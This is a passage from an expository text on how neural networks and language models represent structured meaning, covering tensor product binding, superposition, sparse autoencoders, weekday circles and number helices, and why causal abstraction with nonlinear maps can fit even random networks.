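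Random patterns prevent useful generalisation, but a network can still generalise when its single units are unreadable. Suppose we replaced every person's generation and branch values with their sum and difference, as with the towns' coordinates in the earlier example. Similar people would still have similar patterns. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, explains when such a change matters. If every unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, one can adjust the weights so that the network behaves exactly as before, with a few qualifications. Whether single units are readable is then almost arbitrary, because it depends on how one writes the network down. This is no longer true when units apply a curved function to their sums, as Hinton's did, so in his network it matters which properties have their own units.

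### Mary loves John, and John loves Mary

The patterns described so far stand for single people, animals or words. Reasoning also needs structured thoughts, and it is reasonable to doubt that overlapping patterns can represent them. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks like Hinton's lack the structure that thought requires.

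They started from systematicity, their term for the fact that certain abilities come together. Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. This is easy to explain in a symbol system, because both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in different places. Symbol systems can also have rules that depend only on the form of an expression. For example, a single rule that turns "*P* and *Q*" into "*P*" works for any two sentences, however long.

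A network could have one unit for "*A* and *B*" and another for "*A*", with activity in the first exciting the second. This produces the right inference, but the "*A*" unit is not a part of the "*A* and *B*" unit, and the connection doesn't help with inferring "*C*" from "*C* and *D*". Similarly, nothing about the design of such a network would make it odd to have a unit for "Mary loves John" and none for "John loves Mary".

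Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that spreading a thought over many units gives its pattern physical parts, but these parts need not be meaningful constituents. Half of the pattern for "Mary loves John" need not mean "Mary". Adding the patterns for the three words doesn't solve the problem, because addition ignores order and "John loves Mary" would have the same sum.

A designer can preserve the order by giving each role its own group of units, as Hinton did in the family network. But then Colin has one representation when the question is about him and another when he is the answer, and nothing in the design connects the two. Hinton acknowledged the problem, asking how anyone could tell that the John in "John hit Mary" has anything to do with the John in "Mary divorced John". His solution was to give each concept a single standard pattern and add a mechanism to translate that pattern into each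 role. He had shown how to build such a mechanism in 1981, but the family network didn't include it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, as transistors can. Such a network would explain systematicity, but only because of the symbols it implemented. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for people who see networks as an alternative theory of thought. Either their networks don't explain systematicity, or they explain it by implementing the theory they were supposed to replace.

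### Binding with tensor products

Paul Smolensky began his work on tensor products in response to this argument. He wanted a distributed code that keeps track of who loves whom. His method treats a sentence as a set of roles, each with a filler, and represents every role and filler as a vector. It binds a filler **f** to a role **r** by multiplying every entry of **f** by every entry of **r** and arranging the products in a table, called the tensor product **f** ⊗ **r**. The representation of the sentence is the sum of the tables for all its bindings.

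For example, take these vectors:

- Mary = (1, 2)
- John = (3, 1)
- lover = (2, 1)
- loved = (1, 1)

The verb stays the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out. To represent "Mary loves John", one binds Mary to the role of lover and John to the role of loved, and adds the results:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Mary ⊗ lover | 2, 1 | 4, 2 |
| John ⊗ loved | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
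| Sum | 5, 4 | 5, 3 |

For "John loves Mary", the same procedure gives the rows (7, 4) and (4, 3). The two sentences therefore have different representations, although they use the same four vectors and the same four units.

To find out who the lover is, one needs an unbinding vector **u** that gives 1 when multiplied with the lover role and 0 when multiplied with the loved role. Multiplying two vectors here means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The vector (1, −1) works, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 and 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Applying it to each row of the sum gives:

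5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1

5 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = 2

The result is (1, 2), which is Mary. The unbinding vector for the loved role, (−1, 2), gives (3, 1), which is John. The vector (1, −1), applied to "John loves Mary", correctly returns (3, 1).

Smolensky proved that this always works if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Two-dimensional role vectors therefore allow exact unbinding for only two roles, so adding the verb as a third role would require a third dimension.

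A simpler procedure uses the role vector itself to unbind. Applying the lover's role vector, (2, 1), to the rows of "Mary loves John" gives 14 and 13, which is five times Mary plus three times John. The result therefore contains a large amount of John as well as Mary. This is another case of interference between overlapping patterns. The interference grows as the role vectors become more similar and disappears when they are orthogonal.

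The numbers 5, 4, 5 and 3 have no obvious individual meanings, so this code belongs in the distributed class. But that depends on the vectors chosen. If one filler unit stood for "female" and one role unit for "the one who acts", the unit that multiplies them would mean "someone female is acting".

### What remains for learning

Smolensky's construction shows that a distributed code can store the structure of a sentence and return its parts without error, even when the patterns for Mary and John overlap. It can also represent sentences inside sentences by using the result of one binding as an input to the next. However, the number of units needed grows quickly. With 100 units for fillers and 100 for roles, a binding takes 10,000 units, and another level with 100 role units takes a million.

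Fodor and Pylyshyn could still object that the table doesn't literally contain Mary. They required a complex representation to have its constituents as physical parts, and those parts to cause what the system does next. Ferrone and Zanzotto describe a distinction between concatenative composition, which leaves the original symbols intact, and functional composition, which only needs a reliable procedure for building the whole. Tensor products compose functionally. Being able to recover the parts probably matters more for reasoning than having them side by side. Smolensky also saw an advantage in not always recovering them. He wanted networks to process the whole table at once, because he thought a network that merely imitated a symbol system would be as brittle as the symbol system itself.

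The harder objection, about explanation, is that a network that can represent both sentences might still have learned to answer questions about only one. In the example, a designer chose the roles, the vectors and the unbinding procedure. A trained network has to find all of these, or something equally good, and then use them for every person, not only those who were lovers in its training examples. Smolensky thought the learning methods of 1990 were too weak to discover how to represent linguistic structure. He added that even if a network did discover this, researchers would need this kind of analysis to explain what it had found.

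Language models have since learned to do such binding from text. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine models do this across ten tasks. A model might read a list of statements such as "Ann loves pie" and then have to answer "Who loves pie?" The researchers intervened on the models' internal activations to separate three ways of finding Ann: by her place in the list (positional), by her pairing with "pie" (lexical), and by a direct pointer to her (reflexive). Earlier studies with short lists had found mainly the positional mechanism. In longer lists it became unreliable for items in the middle, and the models compensated by using the other two. A simple model combining all three mechanisms matched the language models' predictions 95% of the time.

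Such a model keeps a separate activation vector for each word or piece of a word, so it doesn't have to fit the whole sentence into one table. Its solution is also less uniform than Smolensky's, whose unbinding procedure is equally exact for every filler. The models combine people and roles in new ways, as Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, but the mechanism they use for "Ann loves pie" depends partly on where the sentence comes in the list.

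## Meaningful directions inside large language models

Hinton could interpret several units of his family-tree network one at a time, but this rarely works in a large language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron, a single unit of the network, that may respond to city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A model with polysemantic neurons can still have meaningful states, because a meaning can belong to a direction, a fixed pattern of proportions across many neurons.

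### More features than dimensions

The simplest explanation for polysemantic neurons would be a rotation, as in the example of the program that stored towns' coordinates as sums and differences. Each stored number mixed two properties, but there were still as many numbers as properties. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model encodes more features than its activation vector has entries.

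A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, and is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096 = 1/64 in size, so they are within about one degree of a right angle.

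A layer with two units shows how this can work, although its directions overlap much more. Suppose it stores city names along (1, 0), dates along (−0.5, 0.87) and program code along (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network multiplies the activation vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Present in the text | Activation vector | City reading | Date reading | Code reading |
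|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Date | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| City and date | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| City, date and code | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first unit's value changes with each of the three features, so it is polysemantic. The readings are exact when one feature is present, too weak when two are present, and useless when all three are. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of texts, about 3 texts in 10,000 contain two or more. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) makes the general point that extra features can be worth some interference if they are rare and the network's nonlinear functions can remove small errors. Here, replacing negative totals removes such errors.

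*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied superposition in small networks and compared them with real ones. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the simple patterns in early layers, which fits the theory. According to the paper, it is much less certain that the exact geometry of the small networks carries over. Polysemantic neurons are also weak evidence by themselves, because rotating the features relative to the neurons would produce them too.

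### Rewriting activations with a learned dictionary

If features are directions, anyone who knew the directions could rewrite an activation vector as a sum of features. This idea belongs to the linear representation hypothesis, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide into two claims. One is that every feature lies along a single line. The other is that the model's state is a sum of a few such features out of a very large number:

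**x** = *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + …

Here **x** is the activation vector, each **v** is a feature's direction and each *f* is its strength, which is usually zero.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to learn the directions from examples. It computes strengths from **x** and then uses them to rebuild **x**:

**x̂** = *D* · ReLU(*E***x**)

The table *E* turns the activation vector into one number for each dictionary entry, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one entry. Training adjusts both tables to minimise

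‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖ReLU(*E***x**)‖₀

over many activation vectors. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second counts the active entries and charges a price λ for each. Because a count changes in jumps, actual training uses a smoother penalty. Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to find. Researchers name an entry afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most.

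Because each nonzero entry adds a penalty of λ, the reconstruction with the lowest total loss is usually not exact. Suppose the two-unit layer has the activation vector (2, 0.3), and λ is 0.2. Using only the city direction, at strength 2, leaves a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09, for a total loss of 0.09 + 0.2 = 0.29. Adding the date direction makes the reconstruction exact but raises the loss to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Minimizing the loss therefore leaves out the 0.3, whether it was noise or a faint date.

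Engels and colleagues credit two groups, led by Trenton Bricken and Hoagy Cunningham, with successfully applying this method to language models in 2023. The next year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, strengthened an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge. The resulting version of Claude kept mentioning the bridge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that many learned features have much more specific meanings than single neurons, and that some affect the model's behaviour.

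However, the entries are not necessarily the model's own features. A larger dictionary may replace its entry for cities with separate ones for European and American cities, because these fit their examples better and still require only one active entry at a time. This is called feature splitting, and it makes the number of features depend partly on the size of the dictionary. Absorption is a less obvious problem. Since Paris is always a city, a dictionary with entries for "city" and "Paris" would need both to be active whenever Paris came up. It can use one fewer active entry if the "Paris" entry also contains the city direction and the "city" entry stays inactive. Someone who used the "city" entry to detect cities would then miss Paris.

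Dictionaries can also differ between training runs, because training starts from random numbers and quite different sets of entries may achieve almost the same total loss. An entry that appears in one run but not another could still be useful, but it is hard to argue that it is one of the model's basic units. Some researchers avoid these problems by training networks whose features are easier to read from the start.

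### Following features through a computation

To help explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't do, Anthropic researchers in 2025 used attribution graphs. These show how features in one part of a model affect features further on. *Circuit Tracing* explains the method. The researchers train a substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons, components that process the vector at each position in the text separately. The substitute imitates their outputs but uses features that people can interpret more easily. In the graph for a particular prompt, each point is a feature and each arrow is the effect of one feature on another.

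*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, after testing it on an 18-layer model. In his blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison highlights the finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. This suggests that some features stand for ideas and not just for words in one language.

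The graphs describe the substitute, which only approximates the original model, so researchers still have to check an explanation by intervening on the original. The first graphs also didn't explain why attention moved information from one position to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of this step. Each graph still covers a single prompt, so a mechanism it shows may not be the one the model uses on other prompts.

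### A circle of weekdays

Dictionaries and attribution graphs usually treat a feature as a single direction with a strength. This is awkward for days of the week, because Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. A line numbered from 0 to 6 would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, but a circle can put each day next to the days before and after it.

Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a unit circle, with Monday at 0° and each day adding 360/7 ≈ 51.4°. Wednesday is two steps from Monday, at about 102.9°. Five more days add about 257.1°, which reaches 360° and returns to Monday. In coordinates, Monday is (1, 0), Wednesday is (−0.22, 0.97), and Saturday is (−0.22, −0.97), so the first coordinate alone doesn't distinguish Wednesday from Saturday.

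This code is iconic in Johnston and Williams's sense. Each whole is a pair of coordinates, and the distance between two wholes around the circle, divided by 51.4°, equals the number of days between the two weekdays by the shorter route. The code meets the condition with an ordinary geometric distance, whereas the encrypted towns required a distance invented for the purpose.

Engels and colleagues found such circles with sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that a dictionary would cover a two-dimensional feature with many similar entries, because using one nearby entry incurs a smaller training penalty than combining two perpendicular ones. So they grouped similar entries, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right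 order. Mistral 7B, a newer open model, had circles for days and months.

Finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. GPT-2 has one, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" correctly, while Mistral 7B answered 31 and Llama 3 8B answered 29. To test whether the two better models used their circles, Engels and colleagues moved the starting day's position on the circle to that of another day. They also replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all the questions, to remove other information about the original day. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a question about the other day. So the models use the circle to represent the starting day.

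The researchers also looked for the circle with a simpler method, a probe that they trained on labelled weekdays in layer 8 of Mistral. They intervened on the plane found by each method and subtracted the model's score for the new answer from its score for the original one, so a lower number means a more successful intervention. In layer 8, the probe reached −2.58 and the dictionary −2.01. When the researchers reused both planes in layer 6, the dictionary reached −2.32, while the probe had almost no effect, at 0.03. The probe worked better for a known feature in the layer where it was trained, but the dictionary may have captured something more stable.

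### Storing a day and adding days

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers these questions by adding numbers rather than by rotating the circle. To work out what month is six months after August, the model adds 6 + 8 = 14 and only then converts 14 into February. It does the addition in the middle of the network, mostly in layer 18, and they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

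The main evidence comes from moving activations between questions. Putting the internal state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months often made the model answer "February". In the opposite direction, putting the state for "six months after August" into an unrelated addition made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Even when the model had answered "twenty months after October" and similar questions wrongly, its internal state contained the right sum, such as 30, in 63% of interventions, so it had often failed only at converting the sum to a month.

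So a model can store information in a meaningful shape without using that shape to calculate. This is consistent with the earlier interventions, which showed that changing the stored day changes the answer but didn't show how the model does the addition.

The points between days on the circle also seem to mean less than the circular shape suggests. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the representation of Monday towards Sunday, as expected if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift, but clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

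They then gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved its representation of Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the plane of the circle made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore stores the time of day mostly elsewhere. In ordinary web text, the weekdays also formed seven clusters after the researchers removed the shift that each context gave to all seven days.

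Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete, so colours or other continuous properties might behave differently. Their result doesn't make the weekday code less iconic by the formal definition, which compares only wholes that have meanings. But Johnston and Williams expected a small change in an icon to change its meaning slightly, whereas moving the representation of Wednesday slightly towards that of Thursday mostly leaves its meaning as Wednesday.

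### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a more complicated code. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters represent a number *a* roughly as a weighted combination of these nine quantities:

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The quantity *a* places the numbers along a line, and each value of *T* adds a circle that repeats every *T* numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so the whole code is called a generalized helix. The circle with *T* = 10 encodes the last digit. In the sum 27 + 35, 27 is at 7 × 36° = 252° on this circle and 35 is at 180°. Adding the angles gives 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which is the position for 2. The other quantities help identify the answer as 62 rather than 52 or 72.

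To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them addition problems with the wrong first number. They then replaced the internal state for that number with one rebuilt from the helix for the right number, and measured how much the score for the right answer rose. They compared this with inserting the full original state for the right number, and with inserting a state rebuilt using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

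| Task | Full state | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solving *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect and does better than PCA. A control helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. PCA does better on the other three tasks, so the models must represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

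In GPT-J, the model studied most closely, attention moves the helices for the two numbers being added to the end of the question, later components combine them into the helix of the sum, and the last layers turn this into an answer. Feucht and colleagues found circles with the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 when Llama-3.1-8B added months or weekdays, so the model apparently reuses its ordinary arithmetic for the calendar.

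The helix is also iconic, but what it resembles depends on what makes numbers similar. 27 and 37 coincide on three of the four circles because they have the same last digit, while 27 and 32, which are closer in size, are on opposite sides of the circle for the last digit. The helix therefore distorts the distance between numbers if that distance is measured only by subtraction. It better resembles numbers as objects with both a size and a last digit, which is also how people treat them when adding on paper.

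### Directions with the names of words

The directions so far needed a name from a researcher. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found directions that come with names, because each belongs to a token, a word or part of a word that the model can write. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activation vector at one layer affects what the model is likely to write now or later. They average this effect over positions and a thousand prompts:

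*J*ₗ = average of ∂**h**final / ∂**h**ₗ

Here **h**ₗ is the activation vector at layer *l*, and **h**final is the vector at the last layer, at the same or a later position. The table *J*ₗ converts a vector at layer *l* into its average effect at the last layer. The model's output weights then convert that effect into a score for every token. Averaging identifies words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to write, even if the model doesn't write them this time.

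For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

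Exchanging the answers themselves took effect only in later layers, so the model seems to have used the animal before it worked out the number. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction simply contains some of the answer "8".

These directions also behave like symbols that many different rules can use. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the same kind of swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in another way, such as on a helix.

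Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation vector with the word directions that were clearly active, typically about 25, and these never explained more than 10% of the variance. But variance is a poor measure of importance. They built representations of hidden steps without using the lens, and split each into word directions and a remainder. Exchanging the word directions changed the answer in 61% of trials. Exchanging the remainder, which contained most of the variance, changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the remainder from affecting the word directions in later layers.

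Other tasks hardly depend on the word directions. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and, inside the model, replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It must therefore have represented the language in another form too.

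The lens has no single direction for an idea that takes several tokens to name, such as "prompt injection", and some of its readings make no sense to people. Each reading is also an unordered list, so one containing "Mary", "John" and "loves" would not show who loves whom. The reading therefore has the problem that tensor products solved, even if the model itself keeps the roles separate. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, though *J-Space*, a blog post by an outside author, applies the lens to a small example on an open model.

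### Neurons, directions and words as units

When a language model runs on a computer, its rules multiply and add single numbers, so by Johnston and Williams's definition the representational unit is the activity of one neuron or one entry of an activation vector. Many of these units have no clear meaning alone, but patterns across them do. The parts that researchers understand therefore belong in the distributed class, and some of them, such as the weekday circle, are also iconic. The whole model is harder to classify because the distributed class requires every unit to belong to a meaningful whole, and researchers have interpreted only a fraction of any large model. They have so far only shown that the whole model belongs in the unconstrained class, unless one accepts the trick of giving the entire run a single meaning.

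If the unit is a direction, the same model looks much more like a symbol system. Every entry in a list of strengths for "city", "date" and "code" has a meaning, so the list would fit the symbolic class, and also the context-free class if each entry always meant the same thing. A day represented as a point on a circle would still need two entries, which calls for the iconic and symbolic class. But this classification applies only to the list so far, because the list leaves out part of the activation vector that the model may use.

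The layers of a language model pass information through a shared vector, which each layer reads mainly by computing weighted sums. The vector's original axes therefore have no special importance, as in the networks that Smolensky analysed, and this is a good reason to take directions seriously as units. The axes do matter inside the multilayer perceptrons, which apply nonlinear functions, and single neurons there sometimes have clear roles. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's perceptron, that handle the addition of numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

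If output words are the units, a language model is a program that takes in a text and adds one token at a time, with the whole network as its rule. Most words have a meaning that depends on their neighbours, so the model comes close to the symbolic class. It doesn't quite belong there because some tokens are meaningless fragments, such as the "ook" in "crookedly". The symbolic class also requires the written words to entail the model's conclusions, and often they don't. For example, a model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has can answer "8" without writing the intermediate step, "spider".

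A model can do more of its reasoning in words when it writes out the steps. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest word directions inside Sonnet 4.5, it became much worse at answering school mathematics problems directly, but its performance fell less when it could write out its working. Presumably the text then contained intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

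The class changes with the choice of unit because each unit divides the computation at a different place. If the units are words, everything between two tokens is a single step of a rule, and a rule doesn't need a meaning. With neurons as units, that same step contains billions of numbers that all need to belong to something meaningful. Directions are in between, and also depend on how complicated a translation from numbers to meanings the interpreter accepts. A weighted sum is about the simplest translation, so it leaves the interpreter little room to add structure that the model doesn't have.

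## A random network that can be read as any algorithm

A translation more complicated than a weighted sum can itself supply nearly all the structure it seems to find. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained such translations on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The translated models matched a small algorithm perfectly in tests. This is a problem for any classification based on meaning, because an interpretation that fits every network gives no information about a particular one.

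### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a strict test of whether an algorithm describes a network. A researcher pairs each variable of the algorithm with a part of the network, makes the same change to both, and compares the outputs. The algorithm describes the network if the outputs match after every such change, so an interpretation must fit what the network would do under these changes as well as what it does in ordinary runs.

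In the hierarchical equality task, for example, the input is two pairs of items, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The answer is "yes" for KKPP and KPQR, and "no" for KKPQ. One algorithm uses two variables. *L* is 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and *R* does the same for the second pair. The algorithm answers "yes" if *L* = *R*.

Suppose a network's middle layer has two units, *h*₁ = *L* + *R* and *h*₂ = *L* − *R*, and that the network answers "yes" if *h*₁ is further from zero than *h*₂. We test whether the algorithm describes this network by running both on one input (the base) but taking the value of *L* from another input (the source).

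| | *L* | *R* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: KKPQ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Source: KPQQ | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | No |
| Base with the source's *L* | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | Yes |

The algorithm's answer changes to "yes". Copying *h*₁ from the source changes nothing, since *h*₁ is 0 in both runs, and copying *h*₂ gives (0, −2), which is still a "no". So neither unit corresponds to *L*.

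An alignment map solves this by describing the layer in new coordinates. It must be invertible so that we can always convert back. Here the map is *L* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2 and *R* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/2, which turns the base's (0, 2) into (1, −1). Replacing the first coordinate with the source's gives (−1, −1). This converts back to (−2, 0), and the network outputs "yes".

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The base and the source each have four possible combinations of *L* and *R*, so there are 16 ways to swap *L*. The alignment map gets all 16 right. Treating either unit as *L* gets 8 right, which is no better than guessing.

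In a real network, nobody knows the right map in advance, so researchers train one. They perform a swap, let the rest of the network run, and adjust the map whenever the output differs from the algorithm's. Then they measure accuracy on new swaps. Training fits the map to the right answers but leaves the network's weights fixed.

### Why a free choice of map always succeeds

Sutter and colleagues proved that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task describes any network that meets five assumptions:

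1. The possible inputs can be numbered, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activation vectors, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
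5. The network already solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second one, if we ignore computer rounding.

In the proof, the map sets every coordinate to the number of the input the network received. This is possible because each input has its own activation vector. Suppose the base is input 17 and the source is input 42. Their coordinates for *L* and *R* are then (17, 17) and (42, 42), and replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (42, 17).

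No real input produces (42, 17), because its coordinates correspond to two different inputs. The map can therefore convert it back into any activation vector. To choose one, the map looks up *L* for input 42 and *R* for input 17, works out the algorithm's answer, and picks a vector that makes the network give this answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. Enough slightly different vectors lead to the same answer that each swap can have its own, which keeps the map invertible.

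Without a swap, converting to the new coordinates and back changes nothing, so the map can't correct the network's answers. The network must therefore already solve the task.

The network contributes very little to this success. It represents different inputs differently and can produce every answer, while the map contains the algorithm's answer to every possible swap. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

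### Maps trained on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest used the network's own units as coordinates, the second rotated the activation vectors, and the third was an invertible neural network with up to ten layers.

The networks used for the hierarchical equality task were small, and each item was a list of four numbers. In trained networks, rotations matched the two-variable algorithm much better in the first two layers than in the third. Nonlinear maps matched it almost perfectly in all three layers, so the drop depended on the kind of map and is not enough to show that the network stops representing the two equalities separately. The most complex maps also scored above 80% in networks with random weights.

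The second task was indirect object identification, in which a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the market, and Ben gave a plum to" with "Anna". The algorithm records in one inner variable whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then answers with the other person. Sutter and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size.

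The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the random weights to the finished model. Maps with one or two layers became perfect during training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. So how simple a map can be and still work does seem to reflect what the model has learned, although we can learn almost nothing from the existence of a map.

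The algorithm could be matched even to the two smallest models, which never learned the task. This is possible, despite the apparent conflict with the theorem's fifth assumption, because the accuracy score counts only runs with a swap. In those runs, the map can convert the swapped coordinates into an activation vector that pushes the model towards the right name, even though the model still answers badly without a swap.

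The strict definition also requires the algorithm and the model to agree when nobody intervenes, so the algorithm doesn't describe these random models. Checking for this agreement would rule them out. But it wouldn't make causal abstraction informative, because the theorem applies to exactly the networks that pass the check.

Training can fail to find a perfect map even where the theorem implies that one exists. For another hierarchical equality algorithm, which copies the first item into its inner variable, accuracy stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the network contained the necessary information but that the nonlinear map was too small to extract it.

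### The rock and the wall

Philosophers encountered a simpler version of this problem decades earlier. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that a rock runs every program of a simple kind, if we can freely choose which physical states stand for which program states. Suppose a traffic-light program goes through red, green, amber and red again. A rock warming in the sun also passes through four states. If we call the first and last "red", the second "green" and the third "amber", the rock has run the program. In 1992 John Searle made a similar argument about a wall running a word processor.

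The usual reply is that a program also determines what would have happened under other conditions. If the traffic light has a pedestrian button, the program specifies what pressing it would have done, but the list of the rock's states doesn't. David Chalmers also required the program's state to have several parts, each with its own counterpart in the physical system.

Causal abstraction meets both demands, since every swap tests what would have happened if one part had been different. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) therefore reads the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. Among networks that solve the task, the theorem removes the difference between those that work by a given algorithm and those that don't. It doesn't make a rock a computer, because a rock doesn't solve the task.

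Geiger and colleagues nevertheless keep a broad definition of what it means to implement an algorithm. A researcher who knows the complicated map can control the network through the algorithm's variables, so the match is real in that sense. But they hold that a good explanation should also help people predict what the network will do in new situations. This position is reasonable for someone who wants explanations, but it doesn't help with Johnston and Williams's classes, whose definitions require only that a suitable interpretation exists. Those definitions need to restrict which interpretations count in order to keep the distributed class separate from the unconstrained one.

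### Allowing only simple maps

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, in keeping with the linear representation hypothesis. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of rotations tracked the model's own progress on the task more closely than the accuracy of nonlinear maps did, but it sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may have learned part of the task. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) also argues for simple maps when comparing two networks. A powerful map can produce one network's structure from an unrelated network, so the comparison measures the power of the map.

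Linear comparisons can distinguish some algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The models used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. They compared models by how well their activations convert linearly into one another, and scored how hard it was to tell different algorithms apart this way, from 0 (the difference is always clear) to 1 (there is no difference). The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

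A linear limit would preserve much of what researchers have found in language models. The weekday circle would survive, for example, because a rotation can isolate its plane. But the limit would wrongly exclude some codes that a network can read perfectly well. Suppose a network stores two letters in two units, with *a* as (1, 0) and *b* as (0, 1). It adds the first letter at full strength and the second at a tenth of that strength:

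| Letters | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| *bb* | (0, 1.1) |
| *ba* | (0.1, 1) |
| *ab* | (1, 0.1) |
| *aa* | (1.1, 0) |

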